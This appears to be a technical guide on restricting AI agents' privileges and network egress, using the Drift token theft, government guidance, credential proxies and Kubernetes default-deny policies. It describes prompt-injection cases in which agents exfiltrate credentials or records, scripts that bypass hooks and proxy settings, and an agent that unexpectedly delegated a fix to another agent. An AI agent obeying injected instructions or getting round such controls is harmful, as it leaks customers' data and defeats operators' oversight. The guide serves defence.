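The number of victims is uncertain. In August, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google's investigators knew of over 700 "potentially impacted organizations". By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them (The Hacker News, 2025). Others may not have disclosed it, so the true number is probably between the two.

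No language model made a bad choice in this account. The intruder didn't inject a prompt and, with the tokens in hand, didn't need to run Drift at all. The same tokens taken from a conventional contact form would have given the intruder the same data. The case is relevant to agents because they need access to many systems to be useful, so a vendor that hosts agents for hundreds of companies accumulates many tokens in one place.

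Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published set of addresses and that they should treat logins from anywhere else as suspect. A network rule in Salesforce that accepted the tokens only from those addresses would have blocked the logins that Cloudflare recorded.

### The May 2026 guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on agents in May 2026. The agencies state that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

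Their procurement scenario shows how this happens. An organisation puts an agent in charge of approving purchases and messaging suppliers. To avoid delays, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log shows a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays detection.

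The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would rule out the support agent because it reads personal records and triggers refunds. This advice is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance, which recommends human approval for high-impact actions and special credentials for privileged ones. Organisations would need neither if they kept agents away from such work. The guidance concludes with more gradual advice, which is to introduce agents in steps, beginning with low-risk tasks, and to plan for unexpected behaviour until security practices and standards mature.

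The agencies give no threshold for "low-risk". Operators can lower an agent's risk by cutting its permissions, since a support agent that can open one record can do less damage than one that can open 200,000. But that one record is still personal data. If the company goes ahead, it is departing from the guidance, and someone with the authority to accept that risk should do so explicitly.

### What the surveys measure

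Vendors publish figures that suggest over-privilege is common. Larry Kovalsky, a director at the security company Netskope, cites a May 2026 survey of 275 IT and security leaders in US federal agencies, which Market Connections conducted and Netskope paid for. Only 24 per cent of respondents reported high or complete visibility into the calls that AI systems make to other software. Netskope has an interest in the result because it sells security products for this kind of traffic.

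Respondents rated their own organisations, and nobody compared granted permissions with used ones. A random sample of 275 would give a margin of error of about five percentage points, but Kovalsky does not explain how Market Connections chose its respondents. He also reports one result as a share of agencies, although the survey questioned individuals. He writes that attackers took data from more than 700 organisations through Drift and that nobody had to breach Drift itself, but Salesloft's account contradicts the claim about the breach.

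*How do I stop AI agents from becoming over-permissioned?* (Treadwell, 2026) repeats a claim by CyberArk that non-human identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. CyberArk sells identity management software, and Treadwell's employer, Elisity, sells network segmentation, which divides a network into separately controlled parts. The ratio includes ordinary service accounts and workloads as well as agents. It gives an idea of how many identities a company has to manage, but it doesn't measure whether any of them has more access than it needs. A company can check this for its own agents by comparing the access they have with the access they need.

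### Compare granted permissions with used ones

Treadwell proposes comparing each agent's permissions with its network traffic at least once a month, and weekly for agents that touch production data. The team exports what each agent's identity may reach and lists the systems it contacted in the same period. It then removes permissions the agent did not use and investigates any traffic the permissions do not cover. This advice comes from a vendor, but a team can follow it without buying anything.

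Network traffic shows which systems an agent contacts but not what it does there, so comparing traffic with permissions can miss the most dangerous ones. The support agent contacts the ticket service all day, so its token would seem justified from traffic alone. But the token might also allow it to delete or export every ticket, which it has never done. To find such permissions, the team has to compare what the agent is allowed to do with the individual actions recorded in the cloud audit log, the database's query log and the ticket service's history. The team may first have to turn on logging for reads of stored data.

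A permission the agent hasn't used may still be necessary, because a month of logs can miss a rare need. The team can keep a copy of the old policy, remove the permission, and watch for refused requests, so that the owner can quickly restore the permission if a legitimate ticket fails. The team should first remove permissions that could cause serious harm, such as deleting tickets, even if somebody can imagine a use for them.

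### Give each agent its own identity and narrow it

If several agents share an identity, the logs record only which permissions the group used, so nobody can tell which agent still needs a given permission. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend that every agent have a distinct identity with its own keys. They also recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Google Cloud says that workloads on its platform don't share agent identities by default and that developers can't create long-lived keys for those identities.

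Separate identities lose much of their value if administrators grant permissions to all of them at once. Google Cloud allows an administrator to give one role to every agent in a project or organisation. It suggests doing this for common needs such as logging, but granting access to data agent by agent. If an administrator used the group grant for customer data, new agents would automatically get access to that data.

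The team can then limit each permission by action, resource and time. Treadwell contrasts permission to read from the orders database with "access to data stores", which could mean almost anything. A suitable permission for the support agent would be to read the current customer's record until the ticket closes.

A limit on which records an agent can read works only if the service it calls can enforce that limit. A database login that may run any read query can't restrict the agent to one record, because the agent chooses the record when it writes the query. The team has to create a narrower lookup or configure the database to restrict which rows the login can read.

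Time limits fail when a service checks permission once and reuses the result. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a support agent gets broad access at start-up and keeps it after an attacker compromises a scheduling component. The attacker can then use sensitive account functions because permission is not checked again. The agencies recommend checking identity and authorisation on every request.

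New permissions tend to accumulate after a review. On Google's platform, administrators can counter this with deny policies, which override ordinary grants, and access boundaries, which limit the resources an agent can reach. Hemrajani announced deny policies for agent identities as generally available and access boundaries as a preview. The agent must not be able to edit these rules.

### Issue credentials that expire

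Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen copy is useful. If Drift had held only tokens that expired after an hour, a stolen copy would have been useless within a day. However, OAuth systems often pair a short-lived access token with a refresh token, which its holder can exchange for new access tokens. The Drift intruder also stole refresh tokens, according to The Hacker News, so making only the access tokens expire quickly would have made little difference.

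In Help Net Security's interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, KloudStax technology chief Vinay Thakker says a refresh token stored beside the agent amounts to a long-lived secret. He recommends tying each token to the machine or container that requested it. Google's agent identities do this by binding the token to a certificate, and Google's services reject a copy sent from elsewhere. Developers can turn this protection off, for example to let agents share tokens, but Google Cloud strongly discourages it.

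Token expiry and binding do not stop a hijacked agent from using its own valid token inside its own container. Attackers stole Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, well before an hour-long token would expire.

### Carry the requesting user's authority

Thakker distinguishes between an agent that does a job for the business and one that performs a task for a particular person. The first kind runs under its own identity. Each request from the second kind should also carry the identity of the person who asked, so that the agent can do only what both it and that person are allowed to do. An agent that borrows the user's login can do everything the user can, and one that relies on its own broad credentials can do everything those credentials allow.

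Identity systems implement this through token exchange. When the user signs in, the agent receives a token that proves the sign-in. The agent sends this token and proof of its own identity to a token service, which checks both and issues a short-lived token that names the user and the agent and is valid for one destination. The destination checks the user's and the agent's permissions before it acts. On Google's platform, the logs show both identities when an agent acts for a user, so an investigator can tell these requests from ones the agent made alone.

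The method fails if the destination checks only one of the two names. It also fails if a service passes the token it received to the next service, because someone could then steal it at any stop. Each service should instead exchange the token for a new one. The method gives little protection when the user has wide permissions, because *A* ∩ *U* may then be nearly all of *A*. Goel adds that the company has to run the token service, and that narrow tokens can complicate workflows and reduce how much the agent can do alone.

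The support agent doesn't fully fit either of Thakker's categories. He would have a ticket-sorting agent run as itself, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels. But the support agent also opens one customer's account and replies to that customer, who has no login in the company's identity system.

The ticket service can issue a signed statement that names the ticket and the verified customer. The company's token service exchanges the statement for a token that gives access to only that customer's record. The agent must not be able to write the customer's name into the statement, because an injected instruction could then substitute another customer's. This also depends on the ticket service verifying the customer properly.

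### Keep secrets outside the agent

A credential proxy is a program that holds secrets on the agent's behalf. The agent sends its request without a password or key. The proxy verifies which agent sent the request, obtains a short-lived credential where the service supports one, attaches the credential, and forwards the request. The healthcare company that Maiti describes used such proxies. Some services accept only a permanent API key, and Thakker told Help Net Security that only a proxy can keep the agent from holding such a key.

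Unlike a proxy, a vault or credential store gives the agent secrets on demand. Google Cloud's *Create and deploy an agent with Agent CLI and Agent Identity* describes a deployed agent that retrieves credentials from a managed store. Developers don't have to handle keys by hand, but each credential the agent retrieves is in its environment, at least for a while.

The most serious mistake is letting a proxy sign every request it receives. Suppose the proxy attaches the customer database's password to every query from the support agent. A script that follows an injected instruction could request all 200,000 records, and the proxy would attach the password to that query too. The customer data would leak even though the password stayed secret. Such a proxy is itself a confused deputy, so it has to check the destination, the action and the record before it signs a request.

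Help Net Security's interview identifies other mistakes. If every agent uses one credential behind the proxy, the destination's logs don't show which agent made each request. If the proxy or vault runs on the same machine as the agent, someone who takes over that machine may also get the secrets. A proxy combines many agents' authority in one program, so whoever controls the proxy controls all of that authority.

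### The support agent before and after

Suppose the company's comparison of granted and used permissions finds what the middle column shows. The last column shows the permissions after the changes.

| Source of permission | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud role | The machine's role, which can read all storage, including database backups | Its own role, which can call one model and write the agent's logs |
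| Kubernetes service account | Shared default account that can read other programs' secrets | Its own account, with no permissions in Kubernetes |
| Customer database | Password in the container; any query on 200,000 records | Lookup through the proxy, limited to the ticket's verified customer |
| Hosted ticket service | Permanent token that can read, export and delete every ticket | Read and answer the current ticket through the proxy |
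| Document search | All internal pages | The support team's pages |
| Billing agent | Checks and refunds for any customer | Checks and refunds for the ticket's verified customer |

At 500 tickets a day, the ticket service gains 182,500 tickets a year. A hijacked agent with the old token could export all of them, along with any passwords customers had pasted into them. With the new permissions, it could read one ticket and one customer record of about 1 KB. It could still send that record to the wrong place or request an unjustified refund for that customer, because its task requires access to both the record and the billing agent.

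The agent gets its new role through workload identity. Kubernetes issues the pod a signed token that identifies the agent's service account, and the cloud provider exchanges it for temporary credentials for the role tied to that account. In a common AWS setup, the agent's software sends the token to AWS's token service and no longer needs the metadata service.

Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation* explains that on Google's Kubernetes service, Google's client library gets tokens from a metadata service by default. The agent's connection to that service may therefore remain. If it does, the team has to check whether the tokens are for the agent's own identity or the machine's.

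The switch can also fail without an obvious error. Cloud client libraries look for credentials in several places in turn. If the new setting is missing, perhaps because nobody restarted the pod, the library may fall back on the metadata service, and the agent will keep using the machine's role. The cloud audit log records which role made each call, so the team should check it for several days before relying on the change. The team can then block the metadata address with a network rule.

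Other pods on the machine can still obtain the machine's role, so the team should also remove that role's access to the customer data and backups. The old database password and ticket token remain valid after the agent stops using them. Copies may survive in logs, start-up files or old container images, so the team has to revoke both the password and the token.

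## Choose where the policy is enforced

Narrower permissions do not stop a hijacked support agent from sending the one record it can read to the wrong place. To prevent this, the operators need an enforcement point, a component that every request must pass through and that allows, alters or blocks each one. They could place it inside the agent, beside it, beneath it or further along the route to the destination.

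### Seven possible enforcement points

One place to enforce the policy is a hook, a function that the harness runs before each tool call. Another is a proxy setting, a line of configuration that directs programs to send their web traffic through a proxy. A third is a sidecar, a second container in the agent's pod, which here runs a proxy. The policy can also be enforced on the node, the machine that runs the Kubernetes pods, where the kernel, the core of the operating system, opens every connection for them. A gateway is another option. It sits between agents and the tool servers, models or other agents they call, and it can read those calls.

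A control fails closed if traffic stops when the control breaks. It fails open if traffic continues unchecked.

| Enforcement point | Can the agent avoid it? | Can it identify the agent? | Content it can read | Cost | When it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Yes, the model may act against them | No | Everything on the message list | A little more text in each model request | Fails open |
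| Hook in the agent's code | Yes, through a script or other code in the same process | Yes, but it relies on the agent's own process | Tool name and arguments | Little delay; separate work for each agent framework | Fails open if other code skips it |
| Proxy setting | Yes, any program can ignore it | Only if the agent logs in to the proxy | Destination; contents only if it can decrypt them | One shared proxy | Programs that use the proxy stop; others continue |
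| Sidecar proxy | Not easily, if the pod redirects all traffic to it and the agent lacks root rights | Yes, by pod | Destination; contents only if it can decrypt them | Memory and processor time in every pod | Fails closed while the redirection stays in place |
| Node's kernel | Only by escaping the container or taking over the node | Yes, by pod and sometimes by process | Address and port | Little delay for fixed rules; specialist skills for custom ones | Rules already loaded usually keep working |
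| Cloud firewall | Only if the machine has another route out | Usually only the machine | Address and port; domain name in some products | Low for basic rules, higher for traffic inspection | Rules already in place usually keep working |
| Gateway for tool calls | Yes, if another route to the tools exists | Yes, if each agent has its own credentials | Tool name, arguments and results | A service to run and a short delay | Fails closed for every agent that shares it |

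No control in the table is good in every column, because the controls that can read the most are also the easiest to bypass, and those that are hardest to bypass can read little more than an address.

### Controls the agent can avoid

Defences in the model, such as instructions and training, don't stop every prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark. Attackers succeeded in about 0.1 per cent of single attempts, but in 5 to 6 per cent of cases when they could make 100 attempts and adapt each time, as a stranger could by opening 100 support tickets.

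These defences are weaker when the harmful request comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent a prompt that looked like routine work. One step was to send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's file access and outgoing connections would have helped, because the model had no reason to suspect its user's request.

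A new model can also make old instructions inadequate. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes an incident-response agent at Anthropic, where Clinton is deputy head of information security. In November 2025 the company moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. The agent then, for the first time, asked another agent over Slack to write a fix for the fault it had found. A person still had to review the fix before it reached production, so the existing limits held even though nobody had foreseen the behaviour.

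Hooks are more reliable than instructions because ordinary code makes the decision. *AgentKernel* (2026) examines Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of packages that checks a policy before each tool call. The packages run in the same process as the agent, so any other code in that process can change the policy, skip the check or call the tool directly. A hook also checks only the call that the harness is about to make. When the support agent asks to run a script on a bank statement, the hook can inspect the script but not the connections the script then opens.

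Proxy settings have a similar gap. Most web software follows them, but *proxy agents* (2026) shows that a few lines of code can open a connection that ignores them. In *Connection Escrow*, Gopalakrishna (2026) tested this on a Kubernetes cluster with a proxy that refused all requests. The proxy blocked an ordinary web client, but a direct connection from the same pod reached the forbidden service and retrieved its data.

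Gopalakrishna calls the option that did worse in this comparison a sidecar proxy, but the test relied on a proxy setting, so it doesn't show that a direct connection would get past a sidecar when the pod's own network rules redirect all traffic to it. Another remedy, from *proxy agents*, is to put the agent on an internal network where the proxy is the only way out. A program that ignores the proxy setting then has no route to its destination.

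### Controls outside the agent's process

A rule that redirects an agent's traffic to a sidecar proxy has to distinguish that traffic from the proxy's own, often by the user accounts that the agent and the proxy run under. Gopalakrishna points out that an agent with root rights in its container can escape such a rule by starting a process under another account. Operators should therefore run the agent without root rights and without permission to change network settings.

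The node's kernel can apply a rule to everything in a pod, including programs the agent starts later, so it doesn't have to rely on user accounts. Kubernetes network policies usually take effect at this level. When the agent runs in a virtual machine with its own kernel, the node's kernel can identify less of what runs inside, and a tool on the node would have trouble telling one process from another. Anthropic found a similar problem when the virtual machine it used to contain its desktop agent also kept customers' security software from observing the agent.

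A cloud firewall sits outside the machine, so it still works if someone escapes the container and takes over the node. But AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* warns that network segmentation alone does not verify who is calling, and advises pairing it with authorisation in the application. If the billing agent accepts any caller that can reach it, every pod on a permitted machine can request refunds.

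A gateway can distinguish a call that checks a refund from one that issues it, which none of the address-based controls can do. Podala Narasimha calls the boundary between agents and tools the most important point of control. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a gateway enforces policy only on the calls it can observe, not on what a script does inside its sandbox.

Podala Narasimha's design deals with this by checking some actions twice. The gateway refuses a bad request early, while details such as the user and the tool's arguments are still available. Kubernetes then applies overlapping rules at its API server, which handles every change to the cluster. The second check has less context, but an agent that changes the cluster cannot bypass it.

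### The argument for control in the network

Tran and colleagues argue that the network is the natural place to control what agents disclose, because they want the decision made where the agent cannot influence it. Defences inside an agent depend on the model that an attacker is trying to manipulate, so the same component must both enforce the rule and obey it.

Tran and colleagues borrow from earlier work on company networks. Ethane, a 2007 design, let administrators write the rules in one central place, while simple switches enforced them. The rules worked only if all traffic passed through the switches, and Tran and colleagues apply the same condition to agents. They also adopt an older proposal that machines should have no network access by default. An agent would need a revocable permission for each task, naming the destination, the kind of data and the purpose.

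In this architecture, each agent has a sidecar that receives every outgoing request and message. A control plane, which the agent cannot reach, writes the rules and sends them to the sidecars. The sidecar applies fixed rules to clear cases and sends ambiguous ones to a component that considers the context. It can let a request through, remove data from it, refuse it or ask a person.

This seems to conflict with the end-to-end argument, a principle of internet design that Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark set out in 1984. People often summarise it as advice to keep the network simple and put the intelligence in the computers at its edges. Tran and colleagues read it more narrowly, as saying that a function belongs at the endpoints when only the endpoints can carry it out correctly and completely. For outgoing agent traffic, the endpoint is the agent, and an agent that an attacker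 can manipulate cannot reliably block its own leaks, so that function belongs outside the agent.

This reading fits the case of a hijacked agent, but it covers only one end of the connection. The service that receives a request is also an endpoint, and it often has the best information for deciding whether to allow the request. The customer database can check which record a query would open, whatever route the query took. Control outside the agent still leaves part of the job to do elsewhere. Tran and colleagues claim otherwise, but they concede the point when they list their design's limits. Their sidecar cannot control what an outside service does with data after receiving it, and an attacker may feed it false context through the agent. They also built and measured nothing, so the overhead of examining every request remains unknown.

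### The argument for identity

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) approaches the problem from the side of the systems that receive requests. It applies an established security approach in which systems do not trust a request just because of where it comes from, and operators assume that an intruder is already inside. It calls for giving agents cryptographic identities and setting permissions for each task.

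Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) summarises the guide's implementation advice, which is to make identity-based isolation the primary control and use network segmentation only as a backstop. An attacker who gets through a network boundary can go further if the services behind it accept any caller, so each service should accept connections only from callers its policy names. Pomerium agrees with the guide's approach, but it sells access-control software and so has an interest in this emphasis.

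In Pomerium's account, the guide's entry tier includes verifiable identities and default-deny permissions, while its top tier, meant for regulated industries and other high-risk settings, includes a fresh authorisation check at every action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter and recommend checking every request. The support agent reads personal data and can trigger refunds, so its operators have good reason to follow the stricter advice.

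Segmentation still matters as a backstop. According to jc-aiwiki's *zero trust for ai agents*, a set of notes on the guide, the guide's test for any control is whether it makes an attack impossible or merely tedious. Removing a network path passes this test, but adding a rate limit or using an unusual port number does not. Clinton calls an allowlist for outgoing traffic the strongest control against prompt injection, provided the agent's environment cannot reconfigure or bypass the proxy that enforces it. The allowlist limits where a hijacked agent can send data.

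### Where the two positions differ

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "network". Anthropic's guide ranks identity above segmentation, which usually means dividing a network by address. Tran and colleagues also consider address rules inadequate. Their sidecar checks the agent's role, the data and the purpose, so it covers much of what Anthropic assigns to identity and authorisation. Both say that agents should start without access and should not make the access decisions themselves.

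Tran and colleagues put the main control where a request leaves the agent, while Anthropic's guide puts it where the request arrives. The better place depends on who owns the destination and how the request gets there.

The theft of Drift's tokens shows why enforcement at the receiving end matters. The intruder could use the tokens without running Drift, so a sidecar beside Drift would have had nothing to inspect. Only a check at Salesforce could have stopped the logins.

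Suppose instead that a script in the support agent's container sends a customer's record to an attacker's server. That server will accept any caller, and the company can't put a check on it, so strong identities inside the company don't help. The company has to block the request on its way out.

When two of the company's own services connect, such as when the support agent sends a request to the billing agent, the company controls both ends. It should check the connection at each end so that a mistake in one policy doesn't automatically expose the service.

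### How Connection Escrow holds a connection

A conventional allowlist approves a destination, and any process in the pod can then connect to it until somebody changes the rule. Gopalakrishna's Connection Escrow, published in October 2026, approves one connection at a time. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets administrators load small programs into the kernel, and cgroups, which the kernel uses to group the processes of a pod. The system works as follows:

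1. A program in the pod asks the kernel to open a connection. Before the kernel sends a packet, an eBPF program records the destination, the process and a unique number for this connection, called a socket cookie. It then replaces the destination with the address of an interceptor, a separate program on the same machine.
2. The interceptor uses the cookie to retrieve the original destination and identify the process. It computes a fingerprint of the program file and uses the cgroup to find the pod and its service account. A child process stays in the same cgroup, and renaming a program does not change its fingerprint.
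3. The agent sends its first bytes, and the interceptor holds them. An unencrypted web request reveals its host, method and path, while the opening message of a TLS connection usually reveals only the host's name.
4. The interceptor sends this information to a verifier, which runs in another pod with its own signing key. The verifier applies the policy and signs a verdict that names the cookie and includes a hash of the destination and the first bytes. The verdict also has an expiry time.
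5. If the verdict is valid and allows the connection, the interceptor connects to the real destination, forwards the held bytes and marks the verdict as used. If the verifier refuses or does not answer by the deadline, the interceptor resets the connection. An approval that arrives late opens nothing.

The agent cannot request its own approval, because the system also intercepts and refuses any connection from the agent to the verifier. Developers don't have to change the agent or install anything in its container.

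Binding each approval to one connection prevents a process from obtaining approval for a harmless request and using it for another. But if the verifier's rule permits the ticket service, the verifier will approve every connection to that service, as an allowlist would. A separate decision is useful when the answer can change, for example when the policy limits connections per minute or requires a person to approve an unfamiliar host. The person would have to answer before the deadline, which was one second in Gopalakrishna's test.

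### What the Connection Escrow tests show

The system passed all 36 checks that Gopalakrishna ran, which covered forged, expired, reused and late verdicts, connections from child processes, a renamed program and a verifier that had stopped running. Machines that can't load eBPF programs can use a fallback based on iptables, the older Linux packet filter. The fallback passed 33 of the checks, and the other three concern traffic it does not control.

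On a Kubernetes cluster, six pods each opened 100 connections to a service that the policy permitted, and the system held and released all 600. This shows that the system kept working under load, but not that it would still block forbidden connections under load. In a separate test on the cluster, it blocked three forbidden connections, one of them from a child process, and the forbidden service received nothing.

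Holding a connection took 4.3 milliseconds at the median and 6.8 at the 95th percentile when all the traffic stayed inside one machine. Evaluating the policy took only 0.024 milliseconds of this, and much of the rest was spent contacting the verifier and handling signatures. In the run with 600 connections, the delay was 18 milliseconds at the median and 38 at the 95th percentile, partly because all the programs shared two processors.

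These delays would hardly slow the support agent. Handling the double-charge ticket took 13 requests, not counting DNS lookups. If each request opened its own connection, a delay of 18 milliseconds per connection would add about a quarter of a second to a task with six language model calls.

The evidence is still thin, because Gopalakrishna, an independent researcher, designed both the system and the checks and ran everything on one node. The prototype intercepts only IPv4 connections, so on a cluster that also uses IPv6, an agent could bypass it. An agent can still look up an attacker's domain name, and the lookup itself may carry data. Anyone with root access to the node can remove the eBPF programs. Approval is needed only to open a connection, so an agent can then send further requests over it without approval. An experimental extension checks each encrypted write, but Gopalakrishna says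 hostile code can evade it.

The paper also doesn't explain how an operator should decide which connections to approve. The verifier comes with a basic rule engine, but a company that installed it would still need the inventory and the allowlist, and a bad allowlist would produce signed approvals for bad connections.

### The combination for the support agent

The support agent's operators should enforce the policy in both the node's kernel and a gateway. A default-deny policy in the kernel allows the agent's pod to connect only to the cluster's DNS resolver and the gateway. The gateway then connects to the document search, the billing agent, the customer lookup and the ticket service, and takes over the credential proxy's work. After checking the destination, it also forwards the agent's encrypted connections to the model endpoint and to the cloud services that issue the agent's credentials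 and store its logs. On Google's Kubernetes service, the operators may also have to allow access to the metadata service.

For the pod, this reduces the eight kinds of connection in the inventory to two. The kernel policy stops a script from bypassing the gateway and connecting straight to the internet. The gateway can read tool calls, which the kernel cannot, so it can restrict what the agent sends to the ticket service.

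The customer lookup and the billing agent should check requests themselves and accept only those that carry a token naming the support agent and the ticket's verified customer. If a mistake in the network policy lets another pod reach the billing agent directly, the billing agent will still refuse its requests.

The cloud firewall adds protection if an intruder escapes the container. Its rules can only be strict if the agent and the gateway run on different machines, since a shared machine would need the gateway's access to outside services. The operators can then block the agent's machine from the internet and let it reach only the gateway and the services that Kubernetes needs. This requires at least one more machine, which is a reasonable expense for an agent that reads personal data.

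Hooks and instructions are still useful. The model may treat a blocked connection as a temporary fault and try again. A hook can return an explanation instead, and good instructions make forbidden requests less common. But operators shouldn't count either as a barrier when estimating what a hijacked agent could do.

The operators could run the gateway as a sidecar, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a central gateway as simpler to operate and audit. If a central gateway fails, however, every agent that uses it stops. At 500 tickets a day, an hour's outage would delay about 21 tickets, which a support team can handle, and a second copy of the gateway would make outages rarer. The gateway should fail closed, because an automatic bypass would let an attacker remove the policy by crashing the gateway.

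Operators should use existing software for the gateway where possible. Anthropic reports that standard virtual machines and container runtimes held up in its products while its own components failed. In one case, its custom proxy let an agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account because the upload went to an approved domain. Podala Narasimha suggests agentgateway, an open-source project under the Linux Foundation. Such gateways are much newer than the kernel's packet filtering, so operators should test them before trusting them with credentials.

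Connection Escrow would add little here for now, because the pod has only two permitted destinations and the gateway already allows or denies each tool call. Connection Escrow might suit an agent that must reach many unfamiliar hosts, such as a research agent, once other people have tested the system on larger clusters.

Suppose a tampered internal page contains instructions for the support agent to send a customer's record to an outside site. The agent writes a script that ignores the proxy setting and connects directly, and the kernel blocks the connection. The script tries again through the gateway, which refuses because the site is not on its allowlist. If the instructions are instead to put the record in a reply to the current ticket, every enforcement point allows the destination, and the gateway can stop the reply only if its rules cover the reply's contents.

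## Write a default-deny network policy

The support agent's operators need default-deny rules for both the agent's pod and the gateway. The pod may contact only the cluster's DNS resolver and the gateway, and the gateway may contact the services behind it. The operators can work out both sets of rules from the inventory, one row at a time.

| Connection | Rule | Workload that gets the rule |
|---|---|---|
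| DNS resolver | Allow the resolver's pods, for the names needed | Agent and gateway |
| Model endpoint | Allow one host by name on port 443 | Gateway |
| Hosted ticket service | Allow one host by name on port 443 | Gateway |
| Customer database | Allow the lookup service's pods; only the lookup service may reach the database | Gateway and lookup service |
| Document search | Allow its pods | Gateway |
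| Billing agent | Allow its pods | Gateway |
| Cloud metadata service | No rule, unless the platform issues the pod's own identity there | None |
| Public package registry | No rule, because the container now includes the library | None |

The gateway also needs rules for the cloud services that issue the agent's credentials and store its logs.

### Deny everything, then add two exceptions

A NetworkPolicy is a built-in Kubernetes rule that selects pods by their labels (tags such as `app: support-agent`) and lists the pods, namespaces or address ranges they may exchange traffic with. A pod that no policy selects can connect anywhere. Once any policy selects it for egress (outbound traffic), the pod can open only the connections that some policy allows (Kubernetes' *Network Policies*).

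```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny
  namespace: support-agent
spec:
  podSelector: {}                  # every pod in this namespace
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]   # nothing in, nothing out
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-egress
  namespace: support-agent
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: support-agent}
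  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to:                            # the cluster's DNS resolver
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system}
      podSelector:                 # no dash: both must match
        matchLabels: {k8s-app: kube-dns}
    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
  - to:                            # the gateway
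    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: agent-gateway}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: gateway}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8443}
```

The first policy blocks DNS along with everything else, so the agent needs the second to find the gateway by name. Adding a dash before the inner `podSelector` would make the DNS rule allow traffic to port 53 on every pod in `kube-system`, and on any pod in the agent's own namespace that carries the resolver's label. Running `kubectl describe` on a policy shows how Kubernetes interprets it.

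Both ends of a connection between pods must allow it, so the gateway's namespace needs a matching ingress rule for the agent's pods.

When several policies select the same pod, their permissions add up, so a strict policy cannot narrow a loose one. A standard NetworkPolicy also cannot contain a deny rule. A stray label can therefore undo a pod's restrictions. An older guide from Red Hat, which sells the Kubernetes platform OpenShift, suggests a label that opens all internet egress for pods that need it. If someone put such a label on the support agent, the two policies above would stay in place but restrict nothing. The operators should therefore limit who can change labels and policies in the agent's namespace.

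A NetworkPolicy works with addresses and ports, so it cannot refer to the ticket service by its host name.

### When a policy has no effect

Kubernetes stores NetworkPolicies but leaves enforcement to the network plugin, the component that connects pods to one another. If the plugin does not support them, Kubernetes still accepts the policy, but it blocks nothing. Red Hat found another failure in its own templates, where a setting was passed as the text "true" instead of the Boolean value true, so the template tool left the policy out without reporting an error. Operators can catch both faults by listing the policies in the running cluster and then trying a forbidden connection from the agent's pod.

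Even a working plugin doesn't filter all traffic. Most plugins ignore pods that use the `hostNetwork` setting, which makes a pod share its machine's network address. Traffic between a pod and the machine it runs on always passes, so the agent can reach any service listening on that machine. If the operators create the policy and the pod together, the pod may run unprotected for a short time until the plugin has processed the policy, so they should create the policy first.

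AWS's *Limit Pod traffic with Kubernetes network policies* lists further gaps in the plugin that Amazon supplies with EKS, its managed Kubernetes service. The plugin enforces policies only on Linux virtual machines, not on Windows machines or on Fargate, Amazon's service for running containers without managing machines. It also skips standalone pods, which are not managed by an object such as a Deployment. A harness that starts a standalone pod for each ticket, a sensible way to separate sessions, would therefore run every session without an enforced network policy.

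### Allow outside hosts by name

The addresses of the ticket service and the model endpoint can change at any time, so the gateway needs rules that refer to them by name. Cilium, an open-source network plugin that enforces policy in the kernel, supports such rules. The policy below follows the pattern in Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies*, with invented host names.

```yaml
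apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: gateway-outside-hosts
  namespace: agent-gateway
spec:
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: gateway}
  egress:
  - toPorts:                       # names the gateway may look up
    - rules:
        dns:
        - matchName: "api.tickets.example"
        - matchName: "api.model.example"
        - matchPattern: "*.*.svc.cluster.local"   # services in the cluster
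      ports: [{port: "53", protocol: ANY}]
    toEndpoints:                   # the cluster's DNS resolver
    - matchLabels:
        "k8s:k8s-app": kube-dns
        "k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace": kube-system
  - toFQDNs:                       # hosts it may connect to
    - matchName: "api.tickets.example"
    - matchName: "api.model.example"
    toPorts:
    - ports: [{port: "443", protocol: TCP}]
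```

A second policy would allow the gateway to reach the document search, the billing agent and the customer lookup, selecting them by label as the agent's policy does.

The kernel still compares addresses, so Cilium has to find out which addresses belong to each name. When the gateway looks up the ticket service, Cilium sends the query through a DNS proxy on the same machine. The proxy refuses queries for names the DNS rule does not list and forwards the rest to the cluster's resolver. It reads the addresses in the answer, and Cilium creates an address rule for each one (Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies*). The gateway can now open connections to those addresses on port 443. Each address rule lasts only as long as the DNS answer is valid, but connections that are already open continue.

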